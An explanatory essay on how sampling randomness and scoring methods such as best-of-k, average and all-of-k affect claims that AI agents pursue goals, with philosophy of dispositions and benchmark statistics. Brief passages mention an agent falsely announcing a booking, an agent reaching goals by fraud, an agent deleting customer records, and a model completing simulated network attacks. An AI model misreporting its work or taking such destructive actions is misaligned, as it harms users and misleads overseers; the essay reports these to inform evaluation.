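# Sampling temperature and repeated-trial scores in measuring whether AI agents pursue goals

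## What repeated runs can show about an agent's goals

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to a program that lets it do things like search files, run commands, send messages and book flights. Researchers and companies test these agents by giving them tasks and checking the results. The same agent often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next, even with the same settings, so careful testers run many attempts and combine the results into a score. The way they combine the results matters a good deal when they want to know whether the agent pursues a goal, as well as how often it reaches it.

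Suppose a tester gives an agent the task of fixing a bug in a software library and runs it ten times from the same initial state. On seven runs, the repaired code passes the library's tests. A tester who stopped after one run could have concluded either that the agent pursues the goal of fixing the bug or that it doesn't. Ten runs give a better but still rough estimate of the agent's success rate p, the probability that one run succeeds. Seven successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any p from about 35% to about 93%. Even an exact value of p would not establish whether the agent pursues the goal, because someone would still have to decide how to interpret the failures.

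### How one run unfolds

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. The transcript is the full record of the model's text, reasoning and commands. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by announcing a successful booking when the database holds no reservation. The guide defines an agent as a model working together with a scaffold (or harness), the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

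The model only continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a piece of text about a word long or shorter) that could come next. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Some of the output is reasoning, and some is commands, such as one to search a directory for a phrase. The scaffold runs each command in the environment, here a computer with a copy of the library, and adds the search results or error message to the text, which the model then continues. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat the run as one sequence, the trajectory, which starts with the initial prompt and then alternates between the model's output and the environment's responses until the run ends.

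Temperature controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most probable one. If the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, a high temperature brings the two closer to even and a low temperature shifts weight to the first. At temperature zero, the sampler always picks the first, which is called greedy decoding. In practice, ten greedy runs still differ, because rounding errors, parallel hardware and the way a server batches requests slightly change the computed probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can alter which one the sampler picks.

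Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automated tests, producing 60,000 trajectories. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs with identical settings, depending on the configuration. The trajectories diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference between two runs came at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. That first difference changes the probabilities of everything after it.

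In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class of Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The agent then searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. In the first run, it put the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. In the second, it found the right place and passed. This difference in outcome seems a poor reason to conclude that the agent was pursuing the fix in only one of the runs.

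The environment also adds variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Runs vary outside coding too. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a deployed business system that answers questions from documents it retrieves. It traces the divergence between runs to the planning of what to retrieve, but also counts 185 cases in which two runs made directly contradictory factual claims. So "identical" runs, which share a starting state and settings, may proceed very differently.

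### Pursuing a goal and reaching it

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This is how fully the agent uses its abilities, as distinct from what it achieves (success) and what it could achieve by using them fully (capability).

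An agent's capability can differ from its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues devised a task in which a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks and could measure each block as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. A model that is bad at measuring may do its best and still pick the wrong blocks, and they would count it as fully goal-directed. On a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built using the inaccurate figures. Every model in the study took more measurements per block when estimating a height was the whole task than when it was the first step of a larger one.

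The term "propensity" in that definition has its own literature. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that has the skill to assign staff to tasks in the most productive way, but has an age or gender bias that keeps spoiling the assignments. A test of skill alone would not predict these bad results, because they come from the bias. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also point out that a propensity, unlike a capability, can do damage in excess. This is true of goal-directedness too. Everitt and colleagues observe that it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that stopped at nothing to reach its goal would score very high,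 so a high score does not show that an agent behaves well.

A success rate over repeated runs also does not show that the agent has goals of its own. Everitt and colleagues measured only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. A model may have other aims from its training, such as keeping its output short or finishing promptly, and these can compete with the task of stacking blocks, much as an animal balances its current goal against saving energy. The seven successes in ten are evidence of how the agent handles a bug it was asked to fix, but not of whether it would look for bugs unasked. A failure might even result from a competing aim.

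### Dispositions, and what can mask them

A propensity is a kind of disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. In the standard example, which McKitrick (1999) uses in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, a glass's fragility is the disposition, striking is the circumstance, and shattering is the manifestation. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), dispositions are puzzling because two objects can differ in them purely through what they would do, regardless of what they actually do.

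On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Packing material is a problem for this analysis, because a well-wrapped glass would survive the blow yet seems as fragile as before. Philosophers call the packing a mask because it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. An object can also meet the condition without having the disposition. Suppose a styrofoam dish can withstand a knock, but someone nearby hates the sound of struck styrofoam so much that he will tear the dish apart when he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Similarly, an agent may occasionally reach a goal without pursuing it.

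The philosophers Choi and Gundersen reject the idea of masks. They hold that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. Suppose that one of the bug-fixing agent's three failures happened because the test machine ran out of memory. If masks exist, the agent kept its disposition and the machine masked it. Choi and Gundersen would instead ask the tester to specify more exactly which circumstances the disposition covers, and these would presumably exclude a machine with too little memory. Either way, that failure is weak evidence against the agent. An unlucky draw of a token is harder to classify, because the sampler is arguably part of the system under test, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own dispositions.

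Dispositions also come in degrees. A champagne flute, for example, is more fragile than a tumbler. Manley and Wasserman, whose account the encyclopedia describes, start from such comparisons. They hold that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of striking, each specified in every causally relevant detail. The larger the proportion, the more disposed the object is to break. The suitable proportion depends partly on the circumstance in question and partly on the context in which someone ascribes the disposition. Manley and Wasserman give no figure for it, and on their account an object can have the disposition without breaking in every case.

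Ten runs of one task differ only by chance, whereas the strikes that could test a glass's fragility differ in force, angle and much else. An agent could perform consistently well on one bug and fail on the next, so a tester who wants to measure a disposition has reason to vary the task as well as repeat it. Everitt and colleagues would ideally measure goal-directedness on hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They used four tasks, and find it somewhat reassuring that their models ranked in roughly the same order across them.

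### Desires as dispositions to act

Philosophers often treat desire the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies it with a disposition to act. For example, Janet can want a mango while she is asleep, doesn't feel up to going to the shop, or wants something else more. She isn't trying to get a mango at those moments, but she is disposed to get one and would if nothing stood in the way.

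Robert Stalnaker gave an influential version of this theory in 1984. In the passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*, someone who desires that P is "disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about that P" if their beliefs are true. He defines believing that P as being disposed to do what would generally satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. In the Django example, the first run put the method in the wrong place, but the edit would have gone some way towards the fix if that had been the right place. On Stalnaker's account, this failure can express the desire as well as the success does, provided that a mistaken belief caused it.

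Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the account to agents in a simulated town, Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat this behaviour as part of a disposition to bring the party about. They note that interpretationists would also conclude that the agent has the goal, but because assuming so makes good sense of its behaviour. Both views consider how the agent would act across a variety of possible circumstances, and neither requires a particular internal mechanism. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a related but more sceptical position than interpretationism. It argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the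 system.

A well-known weakness of the dispositional theory is that a tendency to produce a result is not enough to count as desiring it. A person who stutters, for example, is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Everitt and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried using the number of measurements as a sign of persistence. The weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, so the researchers could not use the count to distinguish habit from purpose. Stalnaker rules out many such cases by requiring that the agent act on its beliefs about what will bring the result about.

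Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, judgements of goodness, attention or learning. Others locate goals in inner representations. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as cognitive states that combine with knowledge of the world to organise behaviour. On that view, the ten runs are evidence about something inside the agent, whereas on the dispositional view they sample a tendency that is itself the goal, or a large part of it, so the choice of how to combine the runs matters more.

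Three ways of combining runs are in common use. Best-of-k, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Average-of-k, or pass@1, is the mean result over k runs, which estimates p. All-of-k, or pass^k, is the probability that all k runs succeed. For the agent with seven successes in ten, best-of-k gives a higher score than the average and all-of-k a lower one. Stalnaker's definition as it stands does not determine which score to use, because "disposed" and "tend" leave open whether the agent must pursue the goal sometimes, usually or always.

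## How the same runs give three different verdicts

Suppose that the bug-fixing agent's success rate p is 0.7, and that no run affects another. The chance that k runs all fail is (1 − p)^k, so best-of-k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. All-of-k, the chance that every run succeeds, is p^k. The average stays at p for any k. Over five runs, the agent scores 0.998 on best-of-5, 0.7 on the average and 0.168 on all-of-5. A tester could accurately report that the agent is nearly certain to fix the bug at least once in five runs, or that it is unlikely to fix it all five times.

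With a single run, the three scores are the same. As k grows, best-of-k approaches 1 for any agent that has some chance of success, and all-of-k approaches 0 for any agent that has some chance of failure. An agent that fixes the bug one time in ten scores 88% on best-of-20, while one that fixes it 19 times in 20 scores 36% on all-of-20. A best-of-k or all-of-k score therefore means little unless the tester also reports k.

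### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Testers don't know p, so they must estimate the scores from c successes in n runs. The obvious method is to replace p with c/n in the formulas, which gives a "plug-in" estimate. Another method is to calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs from the n contain at least one success (for best-of-k) or only successes (for all-of-k). Chen and colleagues introduced the best-of-k version in 2021 to test models that write code, and Yao and colleagues introduced the all-of-k version in 2024.

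| Score | Formula if p is known | Unbiased estimate from c successes in n runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| Average | p | c / n |
| All-of-k | p^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. An estimate is unbiased if it equals the true value on average over many repetitions of the whole test.

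The bug-fixing agent succeeded in seven of ten runs. There are 252 possible groups of five runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so the unbiased estimate of all-of-5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. The plug-in estimate is 0.7^5, or 16.8%. Only three runs failed, so every group of five contains a success, and the unbiased estimate of best-of-5 is 100%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why the two methods disagree. The plug-in estimate amounts to drawing k runs from the n and putting each one back before drawing the next, so the same success can count several times. Because a reused run is not a new trial, the plug-in estimate for k above 1 is on average too high for all-of-k and too low for best-of-k, unless p is 0 or 1. The two methods give nearly the same result when n is much larger than k.

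The unbiased and plug-in estimates can be far apart. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The unbiased estimate of all-of-8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, whereas the plug-in estimate is 16.8%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience.

Ten runs are too few to estimate all-of-8, the chance of eight successes in a row, well by either method. If the true success rate per run is 0.8, all-of-8 is 16.8%. The unbiased estimate from ten runs will be 0 about 32% of the time (fewer than eight successes), 2.2% about 30% of the time (eight), 20% about 27% of the time (nine) and 100% about 11% of the time (ten). These results average 16.8%, but no single test gives that figure. The plug-in estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, varies less but averages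 28.7%.

A reliability study by Agarwal and colleagues shows the same instability. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated personality. On a task about refund eligibility, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs, depending on the personality, so its success rate varied only from 0.88 to 0.94. That one extra success raised the all-of-8 score from 0.23 to 0.50.

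### Two agents with the same average

With several tasks instead of the one considered so far, two agents can have the same average success rate but behave quite differently. Suppose agent A has a success rate of 0.7 on each of ten tasks, while agent B always succeeds on seven of the tasks and always fails on the other three.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.998 | 0.7 |
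| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All-of-5 | 0.168 | 0.7 |

On best-of-5, A is far ahead because it nearly always succeeds at least once in five attempts at any task. On all-of-5, B is far ahead because it never fails a task that it can pass. B's three scores are the same because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If a disposition is a tendency that can vary in strength, A has a fairly strong one on every task, while B has one that never fails on seven tasks and shows no sign of one on the other three.

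To get these figures, a tester has to compute the score for each task and then average over tasks. If the tester instead pools B's runs and puts their overall success rate, 0.7, into the formulas, the results are 0.998 for best-of-5 and 0.168 for all-of-5, which are A's scores. Unless every task has the same success rate, pooling makes best-of-k too high and all-of-k too low, because the average hides the tasks on which the agent consistently succeeds or fails.

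### The three scores on real benchmarks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including a hotel chain and a car insurer. Each model did each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. In a typical task, a simulated customer asks for a refund or a change to a booking. The agent has to look up the records, ask for anything the customer left out, follow the company's written policy and update the database. A program then compares the database with the one correct final state, so a run fails if the agent makes a wrong change, misses a change or makes an extra one. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

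| Model | Average | Best-of-20 | All-of-20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 times in 20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 | 222 |

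GPT-6 Astra closely resembles agent B, and Kimi-K3 closely resembles agent A. Their averages differ by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. But Astra gave the same result on all 20 runs for 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so for 99. Astra ranks fifth on the average, second on all-of-20 and eleventh on best-of-20. Kimi-K3 ranks first on best-of-20 and sixth on the other two measures. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on the average and on all-of-20, but ninth on best-of-20.

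Pooling can also give a badly wrong estimate. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.50%, raised to the 20th power, is about 0.03%, but its actual all-of-20 score is 47.53%.

Li and colleagues state that they used the plug-in estimate for the all-of-20 column. With 20 runs and k = 20, there is only one possible group of 20, so the unbiased estimate for a task is 1 if the agent passed every time and 0 if it didn't. The plug-in estimate gives a task that the agent passed 19 times a score of 0.95^20, or 0.36, and one that it passed 18 times a score of 0.12. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, and so hardly distinguishes between models on difficult tasks. However, the plug-in score doesn't show how often an agent passed every run, and Grok-4.3 scores 0.72% even though it didn't pass any task all 20 times.

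The number of tasks passed in all 20 runs is easier to interpret. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks every time, or 13.4%, compared with its reported 17.60%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 every time. Kimi-K3 is therefore slightly behind Opus 4.6 by this count, although it is ahead by the plug-in estimate and its average is 25 points higher.

Claude Opus 5's figure doesn't seem to follow the stated method. Its 47.53% is 241 out of 507 tasks, the share that it passed every time. The plug-in estimate could equal that share only if the model had passed none of the remaining tasks more than 15 times. That is unlikely, because it succeeded in about 60% of runs on the 160 tasks with mixed results. The published figure is probably the unbiased estimate, in which case the plug-in figure would be somewhat higher. The ranking at the top wouldn't change, since Opus 5 also leads Astra by 241 to 231 in tasks passed every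 time.

The best model can also change with the score. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models three times on each task and graded each run, with a pass mark of 0.75. On workflow and dialogue tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average result, at 81.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest all-of-3, at 70.4%. Ye and colleagues then made the agents' tools sometimes return errors. Best-of-3 hardly changed, but all-of-3 fell by up to 24 points. An agent that meets an error in one run usually has two other runs in which to succeed, so best-of-3 is a poor way to detect this kind of interference.

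The gaps are similar in coding. On the 500 software issues described earlier, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, in one of the two scaffolds, solved 34.4% on average, 52.9% on best-of-5 and 15.5% on all-of-5. Devstral-2, a stronger model, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% in the other scaffold. Its scores are closer together, but its best-of-5 score is still about 1.5 times its all-of-5 score.

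Training can change one score and leave another almost unchanged. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The training tasks were similar to those in Thinkingbox-Bench but included none of them. The average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. All-of-5 and all-of-20 also rose, but best-of-5 and best-of-20 did not change by a statistically significant amount. The model seems mostly to have become more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. A tester who used only best-of-20 would have concluded the training made little difference.

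### What the formulas assume

The formulas hold only if the runs are independent and have the same p, which requires a full reset between runs. Suppose a flight-booking agent makes a reservation on its first run and nobody removes it from the database. The second run may count as a success even if the agent does nothing, or it may fail because the seat is taken. Li and colleagues therefore restored the original database before every run and opened a separate session for the agent's tools. They warn that best-of-k becomes unreliable if two attempts share database rows, stored tool results or side effects.

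Dependence between runs can greatly change the scores without affecting the average. Suppose an agent's first run succeeds with probability 0.7 and leaves behind notes that make every later run turn out the same way. Best-of-5 and all-of-5 are then both 0.7, as they are for agent B. With independent runs, they would be 0.998 and 0.168. Partial dependence would have a smaller effect in the same direction. It could arise without any notes, for example if a server fault spoils several runs in progress at the same time. Milletarì and Kundu assume independence throughout and leave dependent runs to later work.

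A fixed p means nothing relevant changes during the test. If a company updates its model halfway through, the success rate might be 0.9 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. The average would still be 0.7. But the chance that five runs from the same half all succeed would be 59% in the first half and 3% in the second, which averages to 31%. The formula gives 17% for a constant 0.7.

The value of p can stay fixed even if conditions differ between runs, as long as they vary in the same way each time. In Thinkingbox-Bench, the simulated customer is a language model whose replies differ from run to run, so Li and colleagues describe their all-of-k results as measuring how well an agent handles a range of conversations. Such a range arguably suits the study of a disposition better than 20 copies of one conversation would, though the opening request, the facts and the customer's aim never change.

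But the variation isn't always harmless. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated customer's replies for invented facts and contradictions. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies overall, but 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 1.7% in those with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flags, but some agents may still have faced a less reliable customer than others.

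The success rate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Li and colleagues count connection errors and errors in the test program as failed runs, so their p is the success rate of the agent together with the equipment that runs it. This may be the right figure for a company that wants to use the agent, but as evidence of a disposition it is too low whenever the equipment causes a failure. The all-of-20 score is affected most, because under the unbiased estimate one dropped connection in 20 runs makes a task count as failed even if the agent succeeded in the other 19.

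### How precise the scores are

A benchmark score can be wrong because there were too few runs or because there were too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. If an agent does each of M tasks n times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

(τ² + w/n) / M

where τ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and w is the mean of p(1 − p), which measures how much the result of a single run varies within a task. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

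Agents A and B are the extreme cases. A has the same success rate on every task, so τ² is 0 and w is 0.21. B gets the same result on every run of a given task, so τ² is 0.21 and w is 0. With ten tasks and five runs of each, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points for A and 14.5 for B. Increasing to 100 runs of each task reduces A's standard error to 1.4 points but leaves B's at 14.5, because the only uncertainty about B is whether these ten tasks are typical.

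Treating 20 runs of one task as 20 different tasks is therefore a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, with success rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. The average was 48.3%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 5's average runs from 62.8% to 70.2%, even though the average comes from 10,140 runs. If those had been 10,140 different tasks, the interval would have been less than two points wide.

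The term τ² matters only if the tester wants to know about tasks beyond the benchmark. Enough runs will remove nearly all the uncertainty about the average on the benchmark's tasks. But a disposition should appear in circumstances that nobody has tested yet, so a tester measuring a disposition has to include the uncertainty about tasks. The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample from some wider population, and if they are unrepresentative, more runs cannot correct the problem.

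Even on a fixed set of tasks, many published results come from too few runs. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that researchers often run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it solved. In the repetitions described earlier, the benchmark score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. A rise from 31% to 33% between one run of the benchmark and another could therefore be luck.

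They also calculated how many times each agent must go through the benchmark to establish a difference, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point difference requires nine passes and a one-point difference requires 36. With 500 tasks, that is 4,500 or 18,000 runs per agent. One pass may be enough for a ten-point difference.

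### Telling 95% from 99%

A claim that an agent reliably does one particular task can draw only on runs of that task, whereas a comparison of averages can draw on hundreds of tasks. Small differences in p matter for such a claim. An agent with p = 0.95 has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, and one with p = 0.99 has an 82% chance. For 100 runs in a row, the figures are 0.6% and 37%. Their best-of-2 scores barely differ, at 99.75% and 99.99%.

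Twenty runs are not enough to tell these agents apart. At the 95% confidence level, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with any p above about 83%, and an agent with a p of 83% has about a one in 40 chance of repeating that record. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate is misleading here because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, it gives an estimated error of zero when every run succeeds, even though a perfect record does not prove that p is 1. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, but it would probably fail some of them occasionally.

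A tester needs about 280 runs of each agent to distinguish one with p = 0.95 from one with p = 0.99, again at the 5% level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This figure comes from the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, and exact tests need somewhat more runs. Showing that a single agent does better than 95% takes fewer runs. At most two failures in 124 runs would show this at the 5% level (one-sided), and an agent with p = 0.99 would meet this standard about 87% of the time.

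## The view that one success in k runs is enough

An agent that fixes a bug in one run out of ten has shown that it can fix the bug, even if it fails in the other nine. The main argument for best-of-k is that a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A success is hard to explain unless the agent was capable of reaching the goal, whereas a failure could come from a dropped connection, a machine running out of memory or one unlucky token early in the run. If such problems masked the agent's disposition to pursue the goal, it may have had that disposition in all ten runs and shown it in only one.

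Best-of-k filters out masks that affect only some runs. Suppose an agent would always fix the bug if nothing interfered, but something interferes with half of its runs at random. Its average is 50% and its best-of-10 score is 99.9%. This is why best-of-3 hardly changed when Ye and colleagues made tools return errors. However, you can't tell from the score whether anything was masked, since an agent that succeeds half the time because its tendency to fix bugs is weak also gets 99.9%. And a mask present in every run, such as a machine with too little memory, may still reduce best-of-k to zero however strong the tendency is.

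### From code samples to agents

Best-of-k became popular in a setting where failures had almost no consequences. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions from descriptions. A sample succeeded if it passed the problem's tests. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. On one problem in the paper, a single sample passed with probability 0.005, so 100 samples would include a solution about 39% of the time.

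Chen and colleagues argued that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes approximates how programmers write code, trying several approaches and fixing mistakes until it works. But they noted that the method relies on an "oracle" that knows the tests and picks the best sample. They also tried choosing a sample without an oracle, using a version of Codex with further training on correct functions. At least one of 100 samples passed for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead kept the sample whose tokens were most probable on average under the model, it passed for only 44.5% of them. So for about a third of the problems, the model wrote a passing solution but this method didn't select it.

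Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests or restructuring code. They describe best-of-3 as indicating capability and all-of-3 as indicating reliability, and found that best-of-3 scores were two to three times as high as all-of-3 scores. Best-of-3 gives only a lower bound on capability, because an agent with a success rate of 0.2 on a task will fail all three runs about half the time.

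Describing best-of-k as a measure of capability poses a problem for anyone who wants to use it to measure goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness by how fully an agent uses its capabilities, which a measure of capability alone would not capture. A defender of best-of-k therefore needs a reason to think that an agent that can pursue a goal is already disposed to pursue it.

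### Dispositions as possibilities

The philosopher Barbara Vetter offers a possible reason in *Dispositions without Conditionals* (2014). The standard account defines a disposition partly by a circumstance, such as being struck, and Vetter drops that part. She takes fragility to be simply a disposition to break, and a fragile vase to be one that can break easily. She supports this by noting that dictionaries explain words like "fragile" and "soluble" with phrases such as "liable to" and "capable of" rather than conditionals.

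Like Manley and Wasserman, she grades dispositions by the proportion of possible cases in which the object displays them. The object's own make-up is the same in every case, while its surroundings, including any packing, vary as much as possible. An object is "fragile" only if it breaks in some minimum proportion of cases, since even bricks can break, but it is "breakable" if it breaks in just one. Breaking a pot therefore proves that it was breakable, just as walking a path proves that it is walkable.

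One success is enough, and best-of-k is a suitable score, if goal-directedness is like breakability but not if it is like fragility. Vetter discusses Manley and Wasserman's example of a concrete block that breaks only when it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with exactly the right force. She considers the block breakable but not fragile. Similarly, an agent that fixed bugs only when the request was worded in one exact way would be able to fix bugs, but it would be odd to call it strongly directed towards fixing them.

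Even for fragility, Vetter sets the minimum low. She says that a fragile glass breaks in only "a few" of the possible cases, because in most of them it is standing safely on a table or at the back of a shelf. Her low threshold doesn't show that a few successes in ten runs are enough, because in a test the agent gets the task on every run, which is more like striking the glass every time. A glass that breaks in a few of all possible cases may break in most of those in which something strikes it.

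Vetter also cares about how varied the cases are. She imagines Ann, who always gets angry when someone shouts at her but never otherwise, and Betty, who sometimes gets angry when people shout, stare, ask her to wait or don't give her the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases, Vetter considers Betty more irascible. Similarly, agents A and B have the same average, but A scores higher on best-of-5 because its successes cover more tasks. But Vetter measures by taking the most varied set of cases available and counting the manifestations. Applied to one run of each of the ten tasks, this method would on average give A and B the same score. It is closer to an average over varied tasks than to best-of-k on one task.

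### Rare behaviour at scale

The practical case for best-of-k is stronger when the behaviour is harmful. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in one run out of 1,000, an average rate of 0.1%. If a company runs it 10,000 times, the expected number of deletions is ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. For someone deciding whether to use the agent, the 9,990 or so harmless runs don't make up for the deletions.

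A short test can easily miss such behaviour. By the same arithmetic, a tester has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a deletion in 100 runs, and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. One observed deletion proves that the behaviour can occur, but a best-of-100 score of zero is weak evidence that it won't occur in 10,000 runs.

Claims that an AI model is the first to do something dangerous are often best-of-k claims. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.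 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and did not finish in any of its ten attempts.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish in these tests, but that is weak evidence of how often each model would finish. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate from about 7% to about 65%, and zero in ten with any rate up to about 31%. If the two models had the same success rate and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 10% of the time. The average number of steps is further evidence that it is better at the task. Some older models had only five attempts at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and even a model with a 30% success rate would fail all five about 17% of the time.

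The institute drew the suitably limited conclusion that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. The testers had told the model to attack, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unasked.

An attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts might not be independent. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, whereas a failed attack on a real company might lead it to fix the weakness that the next attempt needed.

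Mythos Preview didn't finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. The institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, a month later, a newer version finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six.

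### Lucky successes and opposed goals

An agent can also succeed by luck. Suppose a task offers ten buttons, one of which reaches the goal, and a program presses one at random. It succeeds in 10% of runs, so it scores 88% on best-of-20, even though it has no tendency to seek the right button.

Philosophers have the same difficulty with human abilities. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, describes a novice who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded by luck. *Abilities and Success* describes two conflicting intuitions about such cases. Once someone has done something, it seems to follow that they were able to do it. But someone who says beforehand "I can surf that wave" is claiming that surfing it is within their control, and a lucky success doesn't show that it is.

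Kikkert answers by separating control in the circumstances at hand from the availability of an act across varied circumstances. She argues that, of the two, only control involves a kind of local necessity. Repeated runs of a single task seem a natural way to look for control, but the observed best-of-10 result discards most of the information from those runs, because it is the same for an agent that succeeded once in ten runs and one that succeeded every time.

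Another objection is that a tester who accepts one success as proof of a goal can attribute opposite goals to the same agent. Suppose an agent has to tidy a shared folder that contains an old report. It keeps the report in half of its runs and deletes it in the other half. Over ten runs, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 99.8%. The tester would nearly always conclude that the agent has both the goal of keeping the report and the goal of deleting it.

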